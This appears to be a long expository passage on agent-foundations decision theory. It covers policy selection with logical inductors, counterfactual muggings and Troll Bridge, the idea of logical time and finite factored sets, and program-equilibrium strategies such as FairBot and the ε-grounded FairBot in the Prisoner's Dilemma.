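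Early prices can also be inconsistent with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that has not learned by day 17 how "and" works for two particular sentences, φ and ψ. It prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ divides the first price by the second, which gives 1,200 per cent, though their definition caps the result at 100 per cent. Such inconsistencies matter for decisions because an agent that compares its options needs the probability of each outcome given each option.

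Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm is impractically slow and doesn't select which questions to work on. An agent cannot direct it to devote more computation to one rival and less to other questions.

### The algorithm

An agent can use an inductor by running it to stage n and taking the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. But if P_n already reflects the predictor's forecast, the agent takes both boxes, as Drescher's agent did. Its beliefs about an action it never takes may also be worthless. To prevent this, decision theorists have such agents explore by acting at random on rare occasions.

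*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, describes a drawback of exploration in problems with predictors. A random action shows the agent only what happens when nobody expects that action. If an agent usually takes both boxes but randomly explores by taking only one, it will find that box empty, because the predictor expected it to take both. The post suggests letting a much earlier stage of the inductor choose, and having that stage explore among policies instead of actions. Its random choices are unpredictable at that stage, but anyone who computes for longer can foresee them. The agent can thus learn what others do when they know its policy.

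Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, developed this into the following procedure for problem number n:

1. Run the inductor to stage m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. One possibility is f(n) = log n. With logarithms to base 2, a problem number of about a million gives stage 20.
2. For each policy p in a finite set, use the prices at stage m to estimate

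   E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ).

3. Select the policy with the highest estimate, except on rare exploration rounds, when the agent picks a policy at random.
4. Run the inductor on to stage n, give P_n to the selected policy as its input, and take the action it returns.

The market at stage m may not yet trade in sentences long enough to contain the number n, so the estimate concerns an unspecified problem x and uses only the fact that f(x) = m. The policy can look at the real n later. Demski also allows traders exponential time, so that prices at stage m are good enough for sentences about as long as m.

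A policy here can be a fixed action, such as "take one box whatever P_n shows". It can also be "take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n", which leaves the whole decision to the longer computation. The agent decides early how it will use what it works out later, and does most of its thinking in the later stage.

The set of policies must grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. If it contained many policies with poor estimates, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one the market had overvalued. A trader could profit by betting against every policy near the top, and this prevents such overvaluation as long as the trader has time to go through the set. Demski thought some rate of growth would work but did not calculate it.

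Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked what problem policy selection gets right that UDT2 gets wrong. Demski did not expect there to be one, but said that UDT2, unlike policy selection, has no precise definition. A UDT2 agent decides when to stop thinking, whereas in policy selection f sets the stopping point beforehand, and therefore how updateless the agent is.

### Muggings, predictors and blackmail

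Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging using a digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd as heads and even as tails. The agent can compute the digit by stage n but not by stage f(n). At stage f(n), "odd" and "even" each have a price of about 50 cents, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. The agent commits to that policy and pays even after P_n shows that the digit is even. With Nesov's amounts, paying remains the better policy while the early price of "odd" is above about 1 cent. If the early prices already rule out "odd", the policy of paying just loses $100, so the agent refuses.

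Policy selection handles Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough compared with the predictor's computing time, g(n), which is itself less than n. At stage f(n) the agent doesn't know the prediction, but prices can reflect that such predictors have usually been right about agents like it. It therefore expects about $1,000,000 if its policy is "take one box" and about $1,000 if its policy is "take both", so it selects one-boxing. The predictor can repeat the short computation that made this choice, so it fills the box. By stage n the agent can see that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

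The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 per cent chance of one-boxing, an agent can take one box just over 95 per cent of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the money in the box is proportional to the predicted chance of one-boxing, the agent does best by always taking one box.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that stopping the search early is not a general solution for proof-searching agents that face a predictor with stronger axioms. The agent would have to find a proof length at which it could prove both that its choice is still predictable and that the predictor makes no mistakes. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a length exists. An inductor, however, can learn to trust a predictor from the predictor's record, without proving anything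 about its axioms.

XOR blackmail involves an ordinary observation as well as a computation. A predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent, and sends a letter demanding money only if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both (which is what "XOR" means in logic). Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 per cent and costs $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000.

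An agent that treats its choice as evidence will pay once the letter has come. If it pays, there was no disaster and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, the disaster has happened and it loses $1,000,000. The policies look different before the letter arrives:

| Policy | When the letter comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Whenever there is no disaster | $10,990 |
| Refuse if asked | Only when there is a disaster | $10,000 |

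The chance of disaster is the same under both policies, so an agent that chooses its policy early refuses. In Demski's formal version, the letter is one of the sentences on the prover's list. The predictor simulates a copy of the agent that has the letter on its list, whether or not the real agent receives a letter.

Demski was less sure about games between two such agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he thought they might settle on a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player cooperating. Two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating slightly less than the policy prescribes.

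### Troll Bridge

An agent can stay put and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. If the agent crosses because it is exploring at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

| | Exploration round | Any other round |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 5 |
| Cross | 0 | 10 |

An agent that crosses on purpose is safe. But if it starts out believing that crossing is bad, it will cross only when exploring, and each time the troll will confirm that belief. Demski made the stronger claim that a policy-selecting agent will eventually refuse to cross even if it starts with good beliefs.

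Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument runs like this, for n large enough:

1. Suppose that X has a proof that the prover lists by stage f(n).
2. The early prices then value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the selected policy stays.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. So if X has such a proof, X is true.
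5. The agent can follow steps 1 to 4, so its axioms prove the statement in step 4. By Löb's theorem, they then prove X itself.

Once the prover lists X, the agent stays put except when exploring. This makes X true, because the agent crosses only on rounds when the troll is waiting. The argument resembles the earlier self-fulfilling proof that leads an agent to take 5 instead of 10. Exploration was meant to prevent that mistake. It does so in the simple case, because an agent that sometimes tries the better option learns its value, but here exploration triggers the loss.

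A slower-growing f delays this failure but does not prevent it. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the early stage will eventually be late enough for the proof to be available.

Demski had not checked this proof in detail. Christiano did not believe it and thought the phrase "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed more care. He suggested a test case in which a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth strongly favours crossing, and asked what would happen when it tried. The crux is step 2, which assumes that a listed proof changes the prices promptly, but the definition of a logical inductor doesn't say how quickly this must happen.

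Demski replied that some inductors raise a sentence's price to $1 as soon as the prover lists it. With such an inductor, the wealthy trader would lose its money at once, which helps the proof. If the inductor instead moved the price towards $1 quickly but not immediately, he could see how the argument might fail, although he would have been surprised if it did. He agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

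### How early is early enough

The choice of f decides the other cases. A small f(n) keeps more facts out of the early stage, so the agent holds firm in more muggings and against faster predictors. But the early stage then chooses with cruder prices, and the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. In an invented example, let n be 2²⁰, a little over a million. Suppose prices reflect the reliability of predictors from stage 50, a particular predictor's forecast from stage 100, and the digit used in a logical mugging from stage 500. If the digit comes out against the agent, four choices of f give these results:

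| f(n) | Policy chosen at stage | With the predictor | When mugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 1,024 | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| (log₂ n)² | 400 | Takes both boxes | Pays |
| 4 × log₂ n | 80 | Takes one box | Pays |
| log₂ n | 20 | Could do anything | Could do anything |

Only stages between 50 and 100 get both problems right, and the theory does not specify where that window is. Demski called policy selection a dirty trick for this reason. His results describe what the agent will do for large enough n, and a slow-growing f increases how large n must be.

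Demski imagined an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that its code would plant flowers, a burdensome task that the agent doesn't value. Planting is worthwhile if the alternative is never to exist. But if the agent can infer its own existence from its axioms or its senses before it selects a policy, it has no reason to plant anything. A smaller f(n) may not help, because the agent may know at stage 1 that it exists.

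Stuart Armstrong, another contributor, asked whether the agent could look for muggings and predictors at the start and immediately decide how to treat them. Demski answered that the initial prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise such problems. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use, since an agent may want to respond to a fact in a more complicated way.

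Years later, in another comment, Richard Ngo proposed adding a level. The inductor would first run to stage f(f(n)), and the prices there would determine how to use the prices at stage f(n), which in turn would determine how to use P_n. In the example, if f(n) is (log₂ n)², the prices at stage 75 would determine how to use those at stage 400. Stage 75 is inside the window, so the agent would now take one box. With √n the new level is stage 32, and with 4 × log₂ n it is stage 25. Both are too early to reflect the reliability of predictors, so the extra level could spoil 4 × log₂ n, the only choice of f that worked without it.

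Martín Soto, who had used several levels in his own work with others, replied that they do not solve the basic problem. Each level gives more protection against learning something harmful, but it also lets a less informed stage make decisions. He argued that a stage is too early if it has not learned enough and too late if it has learned too much. Nobody can tell in general which stage is right without already knowing which facts to learn, and that takes either long thought or a lucky starting point. He concluded that we should look for an f that suits the problems we expect to meet, instead of a general solution with a proof.

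Soto did not offer a formal proof, but a small change to the example supports him. Suppose the only way to find out whether a predictor is reliable is to work out its forecast. The agent then learns the useful fact no earlier than the harmful one, so no f can give a stage between them. Strong had similar difficulty telling a schemer from a rock. A good f may still exist for problems where general facts about predictors come first, as they often seem to.

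Demski preferred to start from human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. He thought ignoring too much or too little could be a serious mistake. An agent that ignores too much may let its actions depend on beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

An agent that has selected its policy is stuck with it, even if it later works out that another policy would have been better. Demski suggested that a clever policy could consult P_n about what a better policy would do and copy it, but nothing guarantees that the early stage will choose such a policy. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to regret its earlier choices.

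### Observations that no plan covers

Alex Appel, who worked on the same problems, explained why a plan can never cover all of an agent's thinking. Appel calls an observation plannable if the agent could write down beforehand how to react to it. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega's request is plannable. But to choose a plan, an agent must first compute things such as each plan's expected utility and how others will respond to it. Those results also affect what the agent does, so they are observations too, and the plan has no instructions for them. In policy selection, the agent has a plan for P_n but none for the earlier prices it used to choose that plan.

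The obvious remedy is for the plan to cover the results of computations too, but a larger plan is harder to choose. An agent that will see five binary digits and then choose between two acts has 32 situations to plan for and 2³², or about four billion, possible plans. If the world can respond to the whole plan, the agent needs to know how it responds to each one. Including mathematical results multiplies the number of plans again, and comparing them takes more computation, whose results the larger plan does not cover.

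Appel therefore proposed a more modest standard. An agent may react however it likes to results it didn't plan for, as long as it doesn't expect to do worse than it would by committing to some fixed response to the results it can plan for. Otherwise it would have reason to wish it could think less. Appel designed an algorithm to meet this standard, but its guarantee requires strong assumptions, and the algorithm did not work when a logical inductor supplied the beliefs.

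Appel also doubted that being updateless about every logical fact is a coherent goal. In the mugging with a digit of pi, if the digit is odd, Omega must decide what the agent would have done if it were even. That world is impossible, so Omega has to invent it, perhaps by simulating the agent and altering the computations that produce the digit. A logical inductor may contain traders that compute pi by standard methods, by approximation, or in forms that Omega would not recognise. If Omega misses enough of them, the simulated agent will still find that the digit is odd. Two agents with the same attitude to muggings could then get different rewards because their traders calculate differently, which Appel considered unfair.

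For this reason Appel thought that an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined world before choosing a policy. In one counterfactual mugging, Omega pays $2 if a coin lands heads and asks for $1 if it lands tails. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a signal that matches the coin three times in four. If it always pays, it averages $0.50. If it looks first, paying is worth $1.25 when the signal indicates heads and −$0.25 when it indicates tails, so it pays only in the first case and averages $0.625. Good's theorem holds again here, provided that Omega keeps the signal unchanged when it imagines the coin landing the other way. If Omega changes the signal too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

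In reply, a commenter described a logical mugging in which Omega doesn't have to imagine an impossible world. At an early date nobody can compute a certain digit of pi, and at a later date everyone can. On the early date, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. On the later date, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. On the early date, the expected payoff is $4.50 for an agent known to pay and nothing for one known to refuse.

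## The idea of logical time, 2018

Policy selection works when the agent chooses its policy before the predictor makes its forecast. "Before" here refers to how much each has computed, and clocks don't come into it. Demski gave this sense of the word a name in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). The term "logical time" came out of a conference call with a few colleagues, and he could not remember who had used it first. (The logical clocks of distributed computing are a different thing. They are counters that put events on separate machines in order, as in *AEP* (2026), a protocol for software agents.)

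### An agent's past and future

Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, had already used the idea. He pictured the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact and arrows run from each fact to the facts it directly influences. The agent is also a node.

- If a path of arrows leads from a node to the agent, that node is in the agent's past, and the agent observes it.
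- If a path leads from the agent to a node, that node is in the agent's future, and the agent controls it, sometimes without wanting to.
- If there is no path in either direction, the node is separate from the agent. Garrabrant borrows the physicists' term "space-like separated".

Dates don't matter in logical time. A storm a million years ago that made no difference to the agent's program or observations counts as separate, and so does a digit of pi that the agent has never computed or used.

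Garrabrant used the division to limit a standard argument for Bayesian probability, which is that anyone who breaks its rules could have made better forecasts whatever the facts turned out to be. Suppose we score forecasts by adding up their squared errors, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives a covered coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails will score 0.52 however it landed, but would have scored 0.50 by giving each a probability of 0.5.

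This assumes that the forecaster's beliefs don't affect which way up the coin is. Garrabrant's counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". Let p be the agent's probability for it. The sentence is true if p is below 1/2 and false otherwise. An agent that obeys the rules must give the sentence's negation a probability of 1 − p, so it scores 2(1 − p)² if the sentence is true and 2p² if it is false. Either way, its score is at least 0.5. An agent that breaks the rules by giving 0.5 to the sentence and 1 to its negation scores 0.25.

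Garrabrant concluded that the usual argument for Bayesian probability covers only facts in neither the agent's past nor its future, because the agent already knows its past and its beliefs may affect its future. He thought this might be why logical inductors, which can price sentences about their own prices, do not seem entirely Bayesian. Probability is still useful for many future observations, since they also depend on facts outside the agent's past and future.

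One commenter replied that if people knew everything in their past, nobody would need detectives. But in Garrabrant's sense, an agent's past contains only what has affected the agent. If an agent sees someone toss and cover a coin, the toss is in its past but the way the coin landed is not. He conceded a harder case, in which someone picks a coin's bias at random, tosses the coin many times and shows the agent ten of the results. The bias influenced those results, so it is in the agent's past, but the agent can only estimate it.

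The same commenter defended the rules with Cox's theorem, which derives them from requirements on any extension of ordinary logic to uncertain claims. The theorem does not involve time or forecasting scores, so Garrabrant's objection does not directly apply to it. The main question is whether those requirements still make sense when believing a claim helps make it true or false.

### Chess and the desert

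Demski gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game out mentally, loses, and moves a different piece. The losing game was only imagined, but the real game depends on how it went, so the player is logically later than the losing game.

Demski also uses Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only if he believes it will pay him there. Once in town, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. In his version the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Ekman can judge the agent because he has seen how other people's expressions relate to their behaviour, and the agent's reasoning resembles theirs. The connection between expressions and behaviour comes much earlier in logical time than Ekman's judgement or the agent's decision about paying.

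Demski told readers not to take logical time too seriously. He called it an informal aid to intuition that adds nothing formally to a theory of logical causality, an account of which computations depend on which. He did not want anyone to define it separately. Logical time therefore depends on a theory that nobody has yet worked out to general satisfaction.

An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later than it in logical time, so two agents that try to predict each other compete to be later. Whether being later helps depends on the game. The table uses the payoffs from earlier sections and assumes that the later player knows the earlier one's move and makes the best reply.

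| Game | Earlier player gets | Later player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |

In matching pennies, the later player can beat any move. In Chicken, the earlier player can go straight, and the later player's best reply is to swerve. Being earlier helps if one of your moves makes the other player's best reply good for you.

In a Nash equilibrium each player's move is a best reply to the other's actual move, as if each came after the other. Demski left open whether logical time can really contain such loops, or whether they are a flaw in traditional game theory. (His title refers to a further claim, that an agent can treat simpler versions of its problem as earlier rounds of the same game.)

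### Ordering facts by their proofs

Demski suggested some toy models in which the order is definite. In one, a program lists every theorem of some formal system, with the shortest proofs first. One theorem is earlier than another if the program lists it first.

Such a list might also tell us what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Garrabrant had conjectured that if there is a short proof that A implies B, then B really would be true if A were. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests this on an agent with two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10.

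Since PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, taking action 1 would pay 10. But the agent never takes it:

1. Suppose PA proved that action 1 pays 10. The agent would then take action 1, and PA could prove that it does.
2. PA would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and so that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2.

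The same reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This is the wrong claim about action 1, and PA never proves the right one.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried comparing two lengths. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of a claim φ from some assumptions. The claim then has the value

d(not φ) / (d(φ) + d(not φ)).

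If the shortest proof of φ takes 20 lines and the shortest proof of its negation takes 980, φ has a value of 0.98. This gives an answer even when the assumptions contradict each other. The example assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. "The payoff is 10" follows almost immediately, but a proof of the opposite has to go through Gödel's theorem, so the claim gets a value near 1. Another counterexample showed that this version fails too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers, but it had to use something more general than probabilities.

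### Two dimensions and a loop

The order of the list depends on the axioms, since adding axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. In the proof version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC. The agent has to write out the predictor's whole run, while the predictor relies on a short proof. According to *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, the length of that short proof grows only about as fast as the number of digits in N, the limit on the predictor's search.

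The agent is later than the predictor in proof length, because it continues long after the predictor has stopped, but earlier in logical strength, because the predictor's axioms settle what PA can prove and therefore what the agent will do. This creates a loop that the agent cannot recognise from inside PA. It treats the predictor as an earlier computation that it cannot affect, so it takes both boxes. We can see that the forecast depends on the agent's program, and that an agent could do better by acting as if it controlled the forecast.

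The loop does not depend on the limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* removes the limit by giving one side a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will stop. The other side has weaker axioms but a more powerful oracle. The results are the same as with the limit.

Demski thought that logical induction more or less merges the two dimensions, computing time and logical strength, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics prove. For instance, a trader who buys whatever ZFC proves will grow richer as longer calculations confirm those sentences. An inductor that has run for long enough therefore gets much of the benefit of stronger axioms.

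Two agents that use inductors can still predict each other from what similar agents do in similar situations. Demski says such agents roughly converge to a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players and no player gains by departing from the action it assigns. In Chicken, for example, a coin that both drivers can see might decide who swerves, giving each driver an average payoff of 2.

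An early inductor can also forecast an agent that will compute for much longer, if the agent settles into a reliable pattern. But any method short of running the agent's program can go wrong. If an early forecast gives a 99 per cent chance of one-boxing, and such forecasts are right 99 times in 100, the agent's actual choice still adds about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. That small addition breaks the loop, so the forecast comes before the choice even though the forecast is nearly always right.

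A predictor that relies on stronger axioms also runs the risk that they are inconsistent, which is easy to forget because we usually assume they are consistent. Many mathematicians thought the early axioms of set theory were safe until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

### Is there one order?

Readers first questioned the name. Gordon Seidoh Worley thought "logical" was an odd word for a view that defines time by what it does. He preferred to speak of functional theories of time, and cited Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty as philosophers who had suggested something similar. Demski agreed that "functional time" made sense but kept "logical time" because it brings out the paradox that logical truth is timeless, yet any logical system has to prove some things before others.

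A more serious difficulty is that an agent can take account of only part of a computation. A commenter called dranorter, who seems to have been among the first to discuss the term, mentioned agents that calculate a rival's exact behaviour but refuse to look at certain aspects of it. Such an agent is later than its rival in some respects and earlier in others. Another reader proposed that players could learn from earlier rounds without being able to recall them. Demski replied that the distinction between learning and recalling was not principled, because a learning method can contain a strategy. For example, it might learn to go straight in Chicken after checking that this teaches the other driver to swerve. Dranorter thought that letting memory fail in various ways would produce "a huge mess" instead of well-defined games, but that the result would look more like logical time.

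dranorter also raised the question of whether two agents must share an order, using the example that had first motivated the term. The hitchhiker has lied about paying, and Ekman has noticed. Repeating the promise won't help, since the hitchhiker is the same person who was lying a moment ago. To get a second chance, the hitchhiker must show that logical time has passed:

1. In an imagined earlier round, the hitchhiker got a ride and did not pay.
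2. Ekman learned from this, and a later hitchhiker who did not expect it died in the desert.
3. The present hitchhiker has learned from both rounds, and will not have second thoughts during the drive.

If both had the same history in mind, the hitchhiker could prove this by mentioning a detail, as people do to prove they remember a real event. But each may imagine a different history and have no reason to adopt the other's. dranorter thought the real question was when, and how far, agents have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. Incompatible notions can hurt both agents. In Chicken, for example, if each driver thinks they decide first and expects the other to adapt, both go straight and get 0.

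### Attempts to make it precise

Garrabrant returned to the subject in *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021). He described time as causality and identified two problems with logical time: nobody knows where its order comes from or how to learn it, and it seems to run in loops. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone who simulates every atom will see the predictor fill the box before the agent chooses, yet the agent should not decide as though its choice made no difference.

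He hoped to remove the loop by separating rough and detailed versions of the same thing. A rough model of the agent's choice would come first, then the filling of the box, then the actual choice in full detail. Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal diagrams handles this badly. The detailed choice determines the rough one, so the natural arrow runs in the wrong direction, from detailed to rough. Adding a second copy of the rough choice doesn't help, because nothing in the theory distinguishes the two copies.

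Later that year Garrabrant proposed finite factored sets as a replacement. The AI research podcast AXRP introduced the idea in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) using a similar loop from chess, in which each player's move depends on a guess about the other's next move. The theory describes each possible outcome by the settings of some independent factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable is earlier than another if its history is only part of the other's.

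*Finite factored sets inferring time* explains how to infer such an order from probabilities alone. Suppose an agent records a draft decision X and a final decision Y, and Z says whether they match. The draft is "one box" 60 per cent of the time, and the final decision matches it 90 per cent of the time whatever the draft was. Someone who has these frequencies, but no dates, can reason as follows:

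1. X and Z are independent. Unless that is a coincidence, their histories have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so X's history lies within the histories of Y and Z combined. It shares nothing with Z's, so it lies entirely within Y's.
3. In the same way, X and Y determine Z, so Z's history also lies within Y's.
4. Z's history is not empty, because Z varies. So Y's history contains everything in X's and more, and X is earlier than Y.

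This method recovers an order without assuming one, but it starts from a set of possible outcomes. A digit of pi has only one possible value, so ordering logical facts this way requires first choosing some impossible outcomes to include. Appel pointed out much the same problem with muggings that use a digit of pi.

One commenter on Garrabrant's essay suspected that time in decision making is mostly an artefact of how people solve problems. In the duopoly, for example, the equilibrium solves two equations, a = (12 − b)/2 and b = (12 − a)/2, and the answer is 4 each whichever equation we work on first. In 2022 the commenter took logical time more seriously and turned to domain theory, a branch of the theory of computation that orders partial information about what a program does. One state of information is later than another if it contains everything in the other and perhaps more. An agent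 would then reason only with claims that remain true as its information grows. The commenter proposed this only as a direction for study.

*Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) instead keeps the loops. It considers players who can read each other's programs. Information flows both ways while they decide, which creates a loop in what the essay calls strategic time.

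"Logical time" also has a formal use that is closer to Demski's than logical clocks are. *Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies* (2025) describes algorithms with axioms instead of a sequence of steps. It finds that the axioms still put statements in a logical order, because some statements hold only if others do. But this order applies within the description of one algorithm and does not compare how far two rivals have thought.

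## Mutual simulation as repeated play, from 2018

Demski argued in a 2018 essay on logical time that all games are iterated games, even those that people play only once. An agent forecasts the outcome of a decision by comparing it with similar problems that are small enough to work through. One such problem is the same game between players who have had less time to think. The agent's forecast depends on how these smaller games went, so it comes after them in logical time, and the agent can treat them as earlier rounds.

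A strategy for repeated games can then work in a single encounter. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Two people who meet once have no last move to copy, but if each can work out what the other would do after a little less thought, each can copy that instead. If one player is inclined to defect, the other will foresee it and defect too.

Demski did not say how the players would settle which smaller games count, so the argument remains an analogy for agents in general. It is exact for computer programs that can read or run one another.

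### FairBot and Grim Trigger

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then makes the move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The simplest program that achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and several others, including Rubinstein, later rediscovered it.

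This equilibrium breaks if one player adds an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Daniel Filan in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that many entries to an early tournament searched the other program's code for particular words instead. As he recalled, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) published the idea, which came from unpublished work by Slepnev. The paper's programs can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of themselves, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

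Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever. If PA proves that both cooperate, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do cooperate. This implication is itself provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when each program checks only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, as a real program must.

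Many readers find this hard to picture, since mutual suspicion seems just as consistent as mutual trust. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives an equivalent definition that makes the reasoning easier to follow. One player betrays another if it defects although there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player defects only if it cannot rule out that the other will betray it. The argument is then short:

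1. Suppose a fair player has a proof that the other will cooperate. It can rule out betrayal, so it cooperates.
2. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone.
3. Two fair players who can prove this about each other both cooperate.

The argument itself does not use Löb's theorem, although showing that the two definitions are equivalent does.

Demski's essay *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats FairBot as a strategy for a repeated game. The behavior of such programs can be calculated in imaginary rounds, where "there is a proof of X" counts as true in a round if X has been true in every earlier round. Round 1 has no earlier rounds, so everything counts as proved and FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots then cooperate in every round. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates in round 1 and defects from round 2 onwards. This is Grim Trigger, the strategy that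 cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The real outcome is the one the rounds settle on, so FairBot loses nothing by cooperating in round 1.

Grim Trigger doesn't forgive, because a statement that has been false once never counts as proved again. *infinite modal combat some observations* expresses a wish for a proof-based program that plays true tit-for-tat, defecting only if the other program defected in the previous round. Simulation gives something close to this.

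### Running the other program

A program that simply runs its opponent and copies the move never finishes if both players submit it, because each program keeps starting the other. (It would work if one player had to submit first and the other could then choose a reply.) Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a small change that solves the problem. His program does the following:

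1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and makes the same move.

Oesterheld calls this the ε-grounded FairBot. It is essentially the NicerBot that Demski thought policy-selecting agents might settle on, except that it uses a simulation instead of an estimated probability.

When two copies meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on until one program in the chain takes step 1. That program cooperates, the one that called it copies the move, and so on back to the start. The chance that the chain has not ended after k programs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length, counting the program that started it, is

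1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 programs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes beyond 44.

The chain is a repeated game when read from its end. The last program has no earlier move to observe and plays round 1. The program that called it observes that move and plays round 2, and so on up to the original program, which plays the final round. *Repeated Games* gives the average number of rounds as 1/(1 − δ) when another round follows with probability δ. If δ is 1 − ε, this is again 1/ε.

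The whole program takes only a few lines of code, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows. It also works on programs too complicated to prove anything about.

### How large can ε be?

Suppose A submits the grounded FairBot and B submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p when it meets A's. B's program receives the same input whether it is playing for real or A's program is simulating it. It therefore cannot cooperate only in simulations, and p is the same in both cases. A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used throughout (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), B gets on average

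1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

If B's program always cooperates, this comes to 3. If it always defects, it comes to 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2. But B might do better by defecting only some of the time.

| ε | Average chain between two copies | B always defects | B's best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 3 (always cooperates) |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.20 | 3 (always cooperates) |
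| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.02 (defects one time in six) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.13 (defects half the time) |

Suppose B's program always cooperates, and B considers making it defect with a very small probability p. Each real defection raises B's payoff by 2, from 3 to 5. Each simulated defection that A's program copies lowers it by 3, from 3 to 0, and A's program copies with probability 1 − ε. The change therefore doesn't help B if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3. B's payoff curves downwards as a function of p, so if this small change doesn't help, no larger one does.

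The limit for tit-for-tat is the same. In a repeated game against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 at once and loses 3 in the next round, which arrives with probability δ, so cooperation is stable only if δ is at least 2/3. If we considered only players who defect forever, δ would only have to be at least 1/2, just as considering only programs that always defect would allow an ε of up to 1/2.

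*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5 and states a single limit, 2/3. With those payoffs, defecting gains 1 whether or not the other player cooperates, so B's average payoff is linear in p. An extreme value of p is therefore always best, and programs that randomise need no separate limit. Only one player needs a positive ε, because one program that sometimes stops is enough to end the chain.

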